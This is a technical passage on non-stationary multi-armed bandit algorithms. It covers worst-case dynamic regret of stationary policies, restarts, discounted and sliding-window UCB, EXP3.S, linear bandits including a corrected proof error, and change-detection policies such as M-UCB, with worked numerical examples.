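Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, saw both responses in a 10,000-round simulation with three arms and rewards of 0 or 1. The first arm paid 1 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. The third paid with probability 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability was 0.9. UCB1, with half the usual bonus, moved to the third arm very quickly when it improved, but took a very long time to return to the first arm afterwards. The recovery rule explains the slow return. After about 2,000 pulls at 0.9, the third arm would need roughly $2{,}000 \times 0.4/0.1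 = 8{,}000$ more pulls at 0.4 for its sample mean to fall below 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

### Both changes at once

Many real shifts make one arm worse and another better at the same time. In the earlier web-service example, the mean rewards for one server and three servers were 0.8 and 0.4 for 600 rounds, then 0.3 and 0.8 for the remaining 400. Under epsilon-greedy, each arm's sample mean tracks its average over time, because the policy picks each arm at a steady rate. The means cross when

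$$600 \times 0.8 + 0.3k = 600 \times 0.4 + 0.8k,$$

which gives $k = 480$. The run ends 80 rounds too soon. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expected dynamic regret is close to 200, hardly better than explore-then-commit's 208. (Chance variation in the rewards and the exploration may bring the switch forward in some runs.)

UCB1 does far better on the same sequence. If every reward equals its mean, UCB1 tries three servers within about six rounds of the jump and stays with them for about 300 rounds. Its dynamic regret over the whole run is about 25, and two-thirds of that comes from exploration before the jump.

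The old data still causes some trouble towards the end of the run. UCB1 has used one server so little since the jump that that server's sample mean is still about 0.79, and the policy goes back to it about once every eight rounds. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, report a similar pattern in a run where all the reward moves from one arm to the other halfway through. UCB soon corrects its estimate for the improved arm but not for the now worthless one, and its regret climbs. They attribute this to the policy's failure to forget old data.

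### How bad a single change can be

These examples suggest that the losses depend heavily on the sequence of rewards. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, look for the worst sequences. "Belief inertia" is their name for the tendency of past averages to resist new evidence. (It is unrelated to convergence inertia, a measure of a policy's robustness to context shifts.) They prove that with just one change point, worst-case dynamic regret grows in proportion to the horizon for all three stationary policies, however an engineer tunes them:

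| Policy | Worst-case dynamic regret is at least |
|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | $(1 - 1/K)\,T$ |
| Epsilon-greedy | $T/8$ |
| UCB, if $T > 4K \ln T$ | $0.07\,(1 - 1/K)\,T$ |

Qian and Wei give $\sqrt{SKT}$ as the best achievable rate. With one change, three arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 245, ignoring constants, compared with the table's bounds of about 6,670, 1,250 and 470.

**Explore-then-commit.** The first bound comes from a simple sequence of rewards. While the policy tries each arm $N$ times, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The policy commits to arm 1, and in the next round arm 1 drops to 0 and arm 2 rises to 1. The policy loses 1 in every round except the $N$ exploration rounds on arm 1, so its regret is $T - N$. Since $N$ can't exceed $T/K$, the regret is at least $(1-1/K)T$. Increasing $N$ leaves fewer rounds on the wrong arm after the change but adds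 rounds on worthless arms before it.

**Epsilon-greedy.** The proof uses two sequences, because a very small $\varepsilon$ fails for a different reason from a larger one. With a very small $\varepsilon$, the policy may simply not try the best arm for most of the run. It loses 1 per round until exploration happens to pick that arm, which makes its regret at least

$$\frac{T}{1 + (\varepsilon/K)\,T}.$$

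If $\varepsilon \le 4K/T$, this is at least $T/5$.

For larger values of $\varepsilon$, arm 1 pays 0.5 throughout and the others pay 0, until arm 2 rises to 1 halfway through the run. By the recovery rule, arm 2 needs as many pulls after the change as it had before. The policy picks it with probability $\varepsilon/K$ per round in both halves, so catching up takes $T/2$ rounds on average, which is all the time that remains. Chance may speed this up, and Mendelson and Tadmor allow for that with the variance of the catching-up time. The resulting bound is

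$$\frac{1}{4}\left(T - \sqrt{\frac{KT}{\varepsilon}}\right),$$

which is at least $T/8$ whenever $\varepsilon > 4K/T$. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 2,360.

UCB is harder to trap because it keeps returning to neglected arms, and the reward sequence that traps it is much stranger. Every arm pays 0 for the first $Kc$ rounds. With identical rewards, only the bonuses differ, so the policy rotates through the arms and picks each one exactly $c$ times. Then arm 1 starts paying 1, and all the others start paying a small reward $\Delta$.

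All the indices are equal at that moment, so the policy picks its next arm at random and misses arm 1 with probability $1 - 1/K$. Suppose it picks arm 2. Let $\beta = \sqrt{2 \ln T / c}$ be the bonus that every arm had before the change, and set $\Delta = \beta$. After $x$ more pulls of arm 2, write $r = \sqrt{c/(c+x)}$. Its sample mean is then $\beta(1 - r^2)$ and its bonus is $\beta r$, so its index is

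$$\beta\,(1 + r - r^2).$$

Because $r$ is between 0 and 1, this is always greater than $\beta$, the index of every other arm. The policy therefore picks arm 2 for the rest of the run and gets no data showing that arm 1 now gives a reward of 1.

With three arms and 10,000 rounds, $c = 400$ gives $\Delta \approx 0.215$. The policy takes 1,200 rounds to learn that every arm is worthless. With probability 2/3, it then loses 0.785 in each of the remaining 8,800 rounds, so its expected regret is about 4,600.

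That is ten times the general bound, because the constant 0.07 has to cover much shorter horizons. For the very shortest, 0.07 is slightly too large. When $T$ is barely above $4K \ln T$, this sequence yields only about $0.047(1-1/K)T$, and it supports 0.07 from about $T = 5K \ln T$. The difference hardly matters in practice, since with three arms both thresholds are below 70 rounds.

The calculation above uses a fixed bonus that depends on the horizon $T$. Mendelson and Tadmor show that the same sequence also traps UCB1, even though its bonus grows with the current round $t$, making neglected arms more attractive over time. Arm 2's average reward has to make up for its smaller bonus, which is no harder than before because $\ln t$ is never more than $\ln T$.

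### Evidence that never arrives

Earlier lower bounds rest on a different argument, about how seldom a good policy tries bad arms. In a stationary problem with two arms, low regret means few pulls of the worse arm. If we divide the run into equal blocks, at least one block must contain no more than the average number of those pulls. If the worse arm becomes the better one during that block only, the policy pulls it too seldom to detect the change reliably and will probably spend most of the block on the wrong arm.

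Longer blocks make the mistake more costly but also contain more pulls that might reveal it. Jones and colleagues give a proof, from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, that balances the two. If a policy's expected regret on the stationary problem is $R$, and $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, then for a long enough horizon some problem with at most two change points costs it at least

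$$\frac{T}{22R}.$$

For a million rounds and a stationary regret of 100, the bound is about 455. A policy that explored more, with a stationary regret of 1,000, would have a bound of about 45. No policy can keep both its stationary regret and its regret when rewards change below $\sqrt{T/22}$, which is about 213 here. Garivier and Moulines likewise conclude that any policy whose stationary regret grows only as $\log T$ must risk losses of order $T/\log T$ when rewards change, and that no policy can guarantee losses below order $\sqrt{T}$.

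The older argument is broader, as it also covers policies built for change, but it is of little use for a policy that explores all the time. Epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ has stationary regret proportional to $T$, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the formula would give only a constant anyway. The bound of $T/8$ shows that constant exploration doesn't protect a policy against change if the policy averages new observations with all the old ones.

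If a policy is slow to change because it rarely tries an arm, it needs to explore more. If it tries the arm often enough but the old data outweighs the new, it needs to give the old data less weight. It can do this by discounting or discarding old rewards, but the simplest method is to restart from scratch at regular intervals.

### Restarting on a schedule

Periodic restarts divide the horizon into $d$ segments of $T/d$ rounds, and the policy discards all its data at the start of each. This limits how much old data it can accumulate, but the policy incurs regret from exploring all the arms again in every segment, even if nothing has changed.

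Mendelson and Tadmor work out the least that this can cost in the worst case. A known result says that for any policy there is some stationary problem on which its regret over $T$ rounds is at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$, provided $K \le T$. A restarted policy faces $d$ shorter problems, each with regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT/d}$. The same hard problem can serve for every segment, because the policy begins each one in the same state. With no change at all, the total is therefore at least

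$$d \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{KT}{d}} = \frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KdT}.$$

Preparing for 100 changes that never come raises this minimum tenfold.

If there are $L$ change points, each can spoil the segment in which it falls. Let $a$ now stand for the policy's constant from the single-change results, such as $1/8$ for epsilon-greedy. One badly timed change then costs $aT/d$, and for $L \le d$ the bound is

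$$\frac{L}{d}\,aT + \frac{1}{20}\left(1 - \frac{L}{d}\right)\sqrt{KdT}.$$

If $L > d$, it is $aT$. The sum treats the segments separately, but joining their bad sequences may require further changes at the boundaries, so the count of changes should be read as approximate.

For UCB with three arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower bounds are:

| Segments ($d$) | No change | One change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restarts) | 9 | 467 |
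| 10 | 27 | 71 |
| 100 | 87 | 90 |

Mendelson and Tadmor conclude that worst-case regret remains linear in $T$ even with restarts. This is true if the number of segments stays fixed as the horizon grows. With ten segments, one change can spoil a tenth of the run, no matter how long the run is.

But an operator can restart more often in a longer run. If $L$ is fixed and $d$ grows as $T^{1/3}$, the first and second terms of the bound both grow as $T^{2/3}$. One change can spoil at most 1 per cent of a run of a million rounds divided into 100 segments, and at most 0.1 per cent of a run of a billion rounds divided into 1,000 segments.

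A slowly growing lower bound doesn't prove that the regret also grows slowly, but a matching upper bound for UCB1 is easy to derive. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the segments containing the $L$ changes add at most $LT/d$ to the regret. Slivkins's guarantee limits the regret in each other segment to order $\sqrt{T/d}$, or $\sqrt{dT}$ in total across them, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. With $d = T^{1/3}$, both parts are of order $T^{2/3}$, which is worse than the best achievable $\sqrt{T}$ but still sublinear.

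Regret under restarts still depends on the policy. Explore-then-commit can achieve regret of order $T^{3/4}$ by restarting at the start of each of about $T^{1/4}$ segments. Epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ has linear regret however often it restarts, because it keeps picking bad arms at random.

A fixed number of changes is an odd assumption for a service that runs indefinitely. If traffic changes about once a day, then $L$ grows in proportion to $T$, and even the best achievable dynamic regret, of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$, grows linearly in $T$. The reward lost per day is then a more useful measure.

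### From worst cases to ordinary shifts

A worst-case bound shows that some sequence of rewards will make a policy perform badly, but not how likely that sequence is. The three sequences above differ greatly in likelihood.

Explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy can fail under quite ordinary conditions. For example, a software update halfway through a run might improve a configuration that had always been second-best. In the web-service example, which was not designed to trap a policy, both policies would typically keep favouring the overloaded single server until the run ended. Engineers should expect these failures in normal operation, especially after a long stable period.

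The case that traps UCB is much less natural. It would take something like a total outage, during which every configuration scores exactly 0 for many hours, followed by a recovery in which one configuration works perfectly and all the others work slightly. On the ordinary jump in traffic, UCB found the better arm within about six rounds. The bound rules out a guarantee for UCB, but it isn't a good reason for an engineer who expects jumps in traffic to reject the policy. A more realistic worry for UCB1 is that the arm it has settled on gets worse while a competing arm stays the same. In that case, the policy kept using the arm that had dropped for most of the next 1,000 rounds.

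The constants in the bounds also don't rank the policies for a particular service. They are minimum values for the worst sequence, and the actual worst case may be much higher, as with UCB's 4,600 against a bound of 470. An engineer can estimate how long a given service's conditions usually stay stable, how far the best arm leads the second-best, and whether shifts tend to worsen the arm in use or improve one the policy has neglected.

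The worst case also depends on what the operator counts as a loss. If any mean reward above 0.45 is acceptable, keeping an incumbent that stays at 0.5 incurs no loss when another arm rises to 0.8, but keeping one that falls to 0.2 does. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* gives the best achievable rates for this milder goal, provided that some arm is always acceptable. In a stationary problem, the total loss can stay below a constant however long the run. With even one change point, growth of order $\log T$ is unavoidable, but this is far slower than $\sqrt{T}$. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, $\log T$ grows by half, while $\sqrt{T}$ grows tenfold.

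## Policies that discount or discard old data

Epsilon-greedy no longer has to outweigh its whole history if it updates its estimates differently. After a reward $r$ from arm $a$, the policy moves its estimate $Q(a)$ part of the way towards $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)).$$

An ordinary average follows the same formula with $\alpha = 1/n$ on the arm's $n$th pull, so its steps get smaller and smaller. With a constant step size $\alpha$, a reward's weight instead falls by a factor of $1-\alpha$ at each later pull of the arm. If the arm's mean reward jumps from $a$ to $b$, its estimate after $k$ more pulls is about $b + (a-b)(1-\alpha)^k$, and it passes a rival's estimate $m$ once

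$$(1-\alpha)^k < \frac{b-m}{b-a}.$$

The number of old pulls no longer matters.

### Seven pulls can take 140 rounds

Suppose epsilon-greedy has run for 1,000 rounds with two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. One arm always pays 0.5. The other has always paid 0 but now starts paying 1. By the recovery rule, a policy that uses ordinary averages needs about 50 new pulls of the changed arm to switch. A policy that uses a constant step size of 0.1 needs only seven, because its estimate for that arm is then $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$, which is above 0.5.

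But the policy tries the improved arm in only 5 per cent of rounds, so seven pulls take about 140 rounds. A larger step size would reduce the number of pulls needed, but even a single pull would take 20 rounds on average, and the policy's estimates would become highly sensitive to chance variation in individual rewards.

If the arm in use gets worse instead, the policy recovers quickly. When that arm's mean falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and a rival's stays at 0.5, the estimate for the worsening arm again takes seven pulls to drop below the rival's. The policy makes those pulls in seven or eight rounds, compared with 1,000 rounds when it used ordinary averages.

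More exploration does help now, unlike before, because outdated evidence no longer builds up along with it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the improved arm takes over after about 70 rounds. The price is twice as many pulls of the worthless arm while nothing changes. If the policy tries that arm in a fraction $p$ of rounds, and the improvement comes after $M$ rounds, the total loss is about

$$0.5\left(pM + \frac{7}{p}\right),$$

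which is smallest at $p = \sqrt{7/M}$. For $M = 1{,}000$, that means trying the arm in about 8 per cent of rounds, for a loss of 84. For $M = 10{,}000$, it means under 3 per cent and a loss of about 265.

Less noise in the rewards would not remove this trade-off. Xiaojin Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, considers rewards with no noise at all, where one pull reveals an arm's current value. The policy still has to keep checking arms that might have improved unseen. For two arms and a single improvement that puts the new arm $g$ ahead, a policy that may lose at most $r$ when nothing changes must risk a loss of order

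$$g\sqrt{T} + \frac{g^2 T}{r + g}$$

when something does (or $gT$, if that is smaller). With $g = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, a budget of $r = 10$ gives about 290 and a budget of 100 gives about 75, ignoring constants.

### Discounted and sliding-window policies

A constant step size counts pulls, not time. An arm that the policy last tried a week ago keeps its estimate, and nothing in the policy registers that the estimate is old. Discounted UCB fixes this by reducing the weight of every past reward in every round. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, each arm has a discounted count and a discounted mean:

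$$N_t(a) = \sum_{s \le t,\; a_s = a} \gamma^{t-s}, \qquad \hat\mu_t(a) = \frac{1}{N_t(a)} \sum_{s \le t,\; a_s = a} \gamma^{t-s} r_s .$$

The policy then picks the arm with the largest index

$$\hat\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln n_t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $n_t$ is the sum of all the discounted counts and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses half its weight in 69 rounds, and the total weight of all the data never exceeds 100.

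When a discounting policy stops trying an arm, the arm's discounted mean stays the same but its discounted count shrinks. Its exploration bonus therefore keeps growing until the policy tries it again, and in a long run it grows far faster than it would under UCB1.

Sliding-window UCB computes ordinary counts and averages from only the last $w$ rounds and uses $\ln \min(t, w)$ in the bonus. If an arm hasn't been played in those rounds, the policy has no data on it and must try it, so no arm goes untried for much longer than $w$ rounds. The policy has to store the last $w$ rewards, whereas discounting needs only two running totals per arm.

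Thompson sampling can forget in the same way. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) draws a random value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on its discounted mean, and picks the arm with the highest draw. The standard deviation is

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_t(a)}},\; \tau_{\max}\right\}.$$

If an arm's discounted count is 10, the standard deviation of its draws is 0.32. After 230 rounds without being played at $\gamma = 0.99$, the count is about 1 and the standard deviation would be 1. The cap $\tau_{\max}$ keeps the standard deviation from growing so large that the draws bear no relation to rewards between 0 and 1. A sliding-window version would compute the count and the mean from the last $w$ rounds. The earlier discounted policy in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) also widens the distributions of unplayed arms, but the paper leaves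 a regret bound to future work.

### Choosing how much to forget

The operator now has to choose the window length or the discount factor, and can set it too high or too low. The table shows sliding-window UCB with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.8 and 0.5 until the better arm's mean drops to 0.2. The figures are approximate and assume that every reward equals its mean, that $c = 2$ as in UCB1, and that the window was full before the drop.

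| Window | Rounds on the worse arm, no change | Loss per 10,000 rounds, no change | Rounds on the fallen arm in the window after the drop | Loss from those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 670 | 26 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 230 | 270 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 47 | 3,400 | 1,000 |

With a window of 100, the policy spends more than a fifth of its time relearning that the second arm is worse. With a window of 10,000, it hardly explores, but the earlier delay returns. If one such drop happens every 10,000 rounds, the window of 1,000 has the lowest total loss, about 310.

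Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, express the two errors as two terms in a bound on the dynamic regret of sliding-window UCB. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is of order

$$wV + T\sqrt{\frac{K}{w}},$$

where $V$ is the total variation. The first term is there because each change can distort the estimates for as long as old rewards stay in the window, which is $w$ rounds. The second is the cost of estimating $K$ arms from only $w$ rewards. The two terms balance when $w$ is of order $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the dynamic regret is then of order $K^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For the example above, with $V = 0.6$, the rule suggests a window of about 820 rounds. The corresponding discount factor is roughly $1 - 1/w$, or 0.9988.

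No policy can do better in general. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, explain the lower bound with a sequence in which a new arm becomes slightly better than the others every $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds. The difference is so small that a policy can barely identify the best arm before it changes. They show that UCB-type policies with scheduled restarts or a sliding window can match the rate of this bound, and that discounted UCB comes close.

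The rule is a guide to scale, not a guarantee for a particular service. In the two-arm example, the explicit constants in Wei and Srivastava's proof for their restarted policy guarantee only that the loss is at most about 27,000, but no policy could lose more than 10,000 in that many rounds.

If an operator can estimate the number of change points $L$ instead of $V$, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of $2\sqrt{T \ln T / L}$ or a discount factor of $1 - \tfrac14\sqrt{L/T}$. With one change in 10,000 rounds, the window is about 610 rounds and the discount factor is 0.9975. Both choices give dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is much lower than $T^{2/3}$ over a long run.

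This faster rate assumes that the best arm's lead stays above some fixed amount, so the policy can rule out a bad arm after a limited number of pulls, however long the window is. If leads can be arbitrarily small, regret in each window may reach about $\sqrt{Kw}$, and balancing this against $Lw$ gives the slower rate $K^{1/3}L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for total regret. An operator whose configurations perform almost equally well therefore cannot count on the faster rate, although choosing the wrong one also matters less.

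### EXP3 and EXP3.S

The policies so far assume that each arm has a reward distribution in each round, even if it changes. EXP3 makes no such assumption. An adversary may fix any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 in advance, and the guarantee still holds. EXP3 gives each arm a weight $W(a)$, starting at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an arm at random, with probabilities
$$p(a) = (1-\lambda)\frac{W(a)}{\sum_{b} W(b)} + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$
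2. Divide the reward by the probability of the chosen arm, to get $\hat r = r/p(a)$.
3. Multiply the chosen arm's weight by $\exp(\lambda \hat r / K)$ and leave the others alone.

Dividing each observed reward by the probability of selecting that arm corrects for how seldom the policy tries some arms. A reward from an arm with a 5 per cent chance of selection is multiplied by 20, so on average the estimated reward per round for every arm equals its true reward.

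EXP3's guarantee, of order $\sqrt{KT}$ apart from a logarithmic factor, is for ordinary regret, which compares the policy with the best single arm, so it doesn't protect against a change of best arm. In the earlier web-service example, running one server beat running three by 0.4 per round for 600 rounds and then trailed by 0.5. The one-server arm therefore leads by 240 in credit when the traffic jumps, and that lead takes another 480 rounds on average to disappear, the same delay as for epsilon-greedy with ordinary averages. The random share $\lambda$ keeps EXP3 trying the three-server arm, but that arm's weight can still fall arbitrarily far behind.

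EXP3.S prevents this by giving every arm a small share of the total weight in each round. In the version that Mengxiao Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, builds on, the policy works with losses (here 1 minus the reward) and updates the probabilities directly. It first multiplies the chosen arm's probability by $\exp(-\eta \hat\ell)$, where $\hat\ell$ is the loss divided by that probability, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Calling the results $\tilde q(a)$, it then sets

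$$q(a) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)\tilde q(a) + \frac{1}{KT}.$$

No arm's probability can fall below $1/(KT)$, so an arm that becomes better by $g$ per round has to make up a factor of at most about $KT$. Based on average rewards, this takes at most about $\ln(KT)/(\eta g)$ rounds. This bound does not depend on the length of the preceding quiet period.

The learning rate $\eta$ plays the part of the window. The regret is of order

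$$\frac{(L+1)\ln T}{\eta} + \eta K T$$

against the best sequence of arms with at most $L$ switches. A small $\eta$ makes the policy slow to follow a switch, and a large one makes it overreact to single losses. With $\eta = \sqrt{(L+1)\ln T/(KT)}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the arms' leads. In the web-service example, with one switch in 1,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.083 and the catching-up takes at most about 180 rounds instead of 480.

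EXP3.S is attractive when there is no trusted model of the rewards. But Wei and Srivastava prefer UCB-type policies, because EXP3-type policies need bounded rewards and their total reward varies a lot from run to run. This variation matters to an operator who will run the policy only once.

### Tuning without knowing the amount of change

All of these rules need $L$ or $V$, which depend on the future. An operator who ignores $V$ and sets $w$ to $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ gets a bound that grows in proportion to $V$ instead of $V^{1/3}$. Cheung and colleagues suggest learning the window as well. Their bandit-over-bandit method runs one bandit policy on top of another:

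1. Divide the run into blocks of $H = \sqrt{KT}$ rounds.
2. List candidate windows from 1 to $H$, each a little under three times the last.
3. At the start of each block, let EXP3 pick one of the windows.
4. Start sliding-window UCB from scratch and run it with that window to the end of the block.
5. Scale the block's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and give it to EXP3 as the reward for that window.

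EXP3 suits the upper level because the best window may change in any pattern. Starting fresh in each block discards data, but the proof requires it. EXP3's guarantee holds only if the reward for choosing a window doesn't depend on which windows the policy chose earlier. If data carried over, the reward for choosing a window of 70 would depend on which arms the policy had tried in the previous block.

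The resulting dynamic regret is of order

$$K^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + K^{1/4}T^{3/4},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of not knowing $V$. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, it outweighs the first unless $V$ is above about 7.6, so the method suits a volatile service better than one with a few changes.

In a run of that size, the blocks are 173 rounds long, so EXP3 has only 58 blocks in which to compare seven windows (1, 2, 5, 13, 31, 73 and 173 rounds). The recommended $\lambda$ is 0.37, so EXP3 picks a window at random in more than a third of the blocks. Some of the windows are too short to hold one reward from each arm. If $V$ is only 0.6, the ideal window is about 940 rounds, far longer than the longest candidate. An operator with even a rough idea of how often conditions change would probably do better to fix the window. In a run of ten million rounds,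 EXP3 has over 1,800 blocks to learn from, and the method looks much more sensible.

Mengxiao Zhang removes the extra $T^{3/4}$ term for EXP3.S-type policies. The algorithm starts EXP3.S with a low learning rate and randomly sets aside about half the rounds for tests. In a test round, helper policies that cover time intervals of many lengths move some probability towards particular arms. If these changes would together have improved enough on the main policy, the algorithm doubles the learning rate and restarts. It does not need to estimate the number of switches or find out when they happened.

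This gives regret of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}\,(\log T)^4$ for every $L$ at once, and settles a question open since 2019. But the logarithmic factor is so large that, with two arms and one switch, and ignoring the constant, the bound falls below the trivial limit of $T$ only after more than a trillion rounds. The result also requires the rewards to be fixed in advance. Earlier work has shown that no policy can achieve the best rate for every $L$ if the adversary can respond to the policy's choices. A web service may well face such responses, since users who get slow responses may leave, which changes the traffic.

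### Linear bandits and a mistake in the proofs

With 42 configurations, as in the web server that Rockembach and colleagues tested, learning about each arm separately is slow. A linear bandit describes each arm by a vector $x$ of $d$ features, such as whether a configuration uses compression, and assumes that the mean reward in round $t$ is $x^\top\theta_t$. A reward from one arm then says something about every arm that shares its features. The unknown vector $\theta_t$ can drift, and the path length

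$$P = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

measures how far it goes in total.

The same ways of forgetting apply to linear bandits. A discounted policy fits $\theta$ by least squares, with weight $\gamma^{t-s}$ on the reward from round $s$, and adds a bonus for feature combinations it has seldom tried. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) introduced such a policy. That paper and one by Cheung and colleagues, who used a window, both gave dynamic regret of order $d^{2/3}P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which would match the best achievable rate.

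*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports gaps in the analysis by Cheung and colleagues that three later papers had reproduced. In *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trace the error to a single proof step, which an early version of their own paper had repeated.

The step concerns how far drift can throw off the estimate. With separate arms, the estimate is an average of an arm's past means, so it can't be further from the current mean than that mean has moved within the window. The proofs assumed the same for $\theta$. This requires that a certain matrix, the product of two symmetric matrices, never stretches a vector. The argument was that the product has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix that behaves well. But the product needn't be symmetric, and eigenvalues alone then settle very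 little. Zhao and colleagues give the example

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the same eigenvalues as the identity matrix, yet $z^\top Q z = -8$ for $z = (1,1)^\top$. They also construct a sequence of arms for which the stretching grows with the square root of the amount of data kept, so no cleverer argument can rescue the step as it stood.

Their correction keeps the algorithms unchanged but weakens the guarantee to order $d^{7/8}P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. They prove the same rate for a simpler policy that restarts on a schedule. The results above for $K$ separate arms still hold, because each arm is its own feature, which makes the matrix diagonal.

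The correction also affects tuning. For $d = 10$, $P = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the original rule gives a window of about 2,150 rounds, ignoring constants, while the repaired analysis leads to a restart every 177 rounds. Zhao and colleagues don't know whether the weaker rate comes from the policies themselves or only from their analysis, so the longer window has lost its justification but isn't necessarily a bad choice.

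Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, improve the discounted version. Their policy maintains one $d \times d$ matrix where the 2019 policy needed two, and they set

$$\gamma = 1 - \max\left\{\frac{1}{T},\; \sqrt{\frac{P}{dT}}\right\},$$

which is about 0.997 in the same example, or a memory of roughly 320 rounds. The dynamic regret is of order $d^{3/4}P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The gain over $d^{7/8}$ comes only from including $d$ in the tuning, and Wang and colleagues say that the older policy would benefit from it too. The improvement is larger for generalized linear bandits, which cover rewards such as whether a user clicks. There the rate falls from $P^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ to $P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which for $P = 1$ and a million rounds halves the bound, other factors aside.

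Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, recover $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by another route, even when the available arms differ from round to round. They split the run into blocks and treat $\theta$ as fixed within each one. Any drift within a block then acts as a small error in the linear model, which their learning methods tolerate without knowing its size. A block of $n$ rounds with total drift $P_n$ has regret of about $\sqrt{n} + nP_n$, ignoring the dependence on $d$. Blocks of about $(T/P)^{2/3}$ rounds balance the two terms.

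For linear bandits with changing sets of arms, scheduled restarts currently have a better guarantee than discounting, although Wang and colleagues note that gradual forgetting often works better in practice when conditions drift slowly. Both methods need $P$ in advance unless a bandit-over-bandit layer is added. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a policy could instead adjust its discount factor as it runs. This is difficult because each round brings only one new reward, which is very little evidence for deciding how heavily to discount old data.

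## Policies that detect a change and restart

Discounting and sliding windows discard old rewards even during long periods when those rewards are still accurate. A policy can instead keep every reward until a statistical test indicates a change, then discard them all and start again, so it relearns only after an alarm. But the test needs recent rewards from the arm that changed, and a policy that has settled on another arm collects very few of them.

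In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) build such policies from a stationary policy like UCB1, a change detector, and a schedule of forced exploration. Forced exploration makes the policy try every arm from time to time, regardless of its past rewards, so that the detector has some data on each.

### One detector in full

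Monitored UCB, or M-UCB, has one of the simplest detectors. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, take the last $w$ rewards from one arm and add up the older half and the newer half separately. If the two totals are $Y_{\text{old}}$ and $Y_{\text{new}}$, the detector raises an alarm when

$$|Y_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old}}| > b.$$

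The operator sets the window $w$, the threshold $b$ and the share $\gamma$ of rounds that go to forced exploration. The policy then repeats these steps:

1. In about a fraction $\gamma$ of rounds, pick the arms in turn. In all other rounds, pick the arm with the largest UCB1 index, using every reward since the last restart.
2. Add the new reward to the chosen arm's record.
3. If that arm has at least $w$ rewards since the last restart, run the test on the latest $w$.
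4. After an alarm, discard the records of all the arms and start again.

The threshold comes from a limit on false alarms. While an arm's mean stays constant, one test exceeds $b$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2b^2/w)$. Over $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most $2KT\exp(-2b^2/w)$. Cao and colleagues set this to $1/T$, which gives

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{w \ln(2KT^2)}{2}}.$$

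Suppose a service has five arms and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, and one arm's mean reward shifts by 0.3. The older and newer halves of the data differ most when the newer half contains only rewards from after the shift.

| Window | Threshold | Largest expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.5 | 30 |
| 800 | 91 | 120 |

With a window of 200, the detector will miss the shift unless chance variation in the rewards helps. After another 100 pulls, the window contains only new rewards and its two halves match again, so comparing them no longer shows the shift. UCB1's averages still include all the old data, so the policy recovers as slowly as a stationary one. A long enough window can detect the shift, because the expected difference between the halves grows in proportion to the window length $w$ and the threshold only as $\sqrt{w}$. Here the two are equal when $w$ is about 460.

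With a window of 800, the expected difference passes the threshold after 304 new rewards. If the shift affects the arm in use and UCB1 keeps picking that arm, those rewards arrive in about 330 rounds. If UCB1 has stopped picking the arm, only forced exploration supplies them. When the policy shares 10 per cent of rounds evenly among five arms, each arm gets one forced pull every 50 rounds. Collecting 304 new rewards would then take 15,200 rounds, but the run lasts only 10,000. The detector would never even test this arm, because it needs 800 rewards from the arm first.

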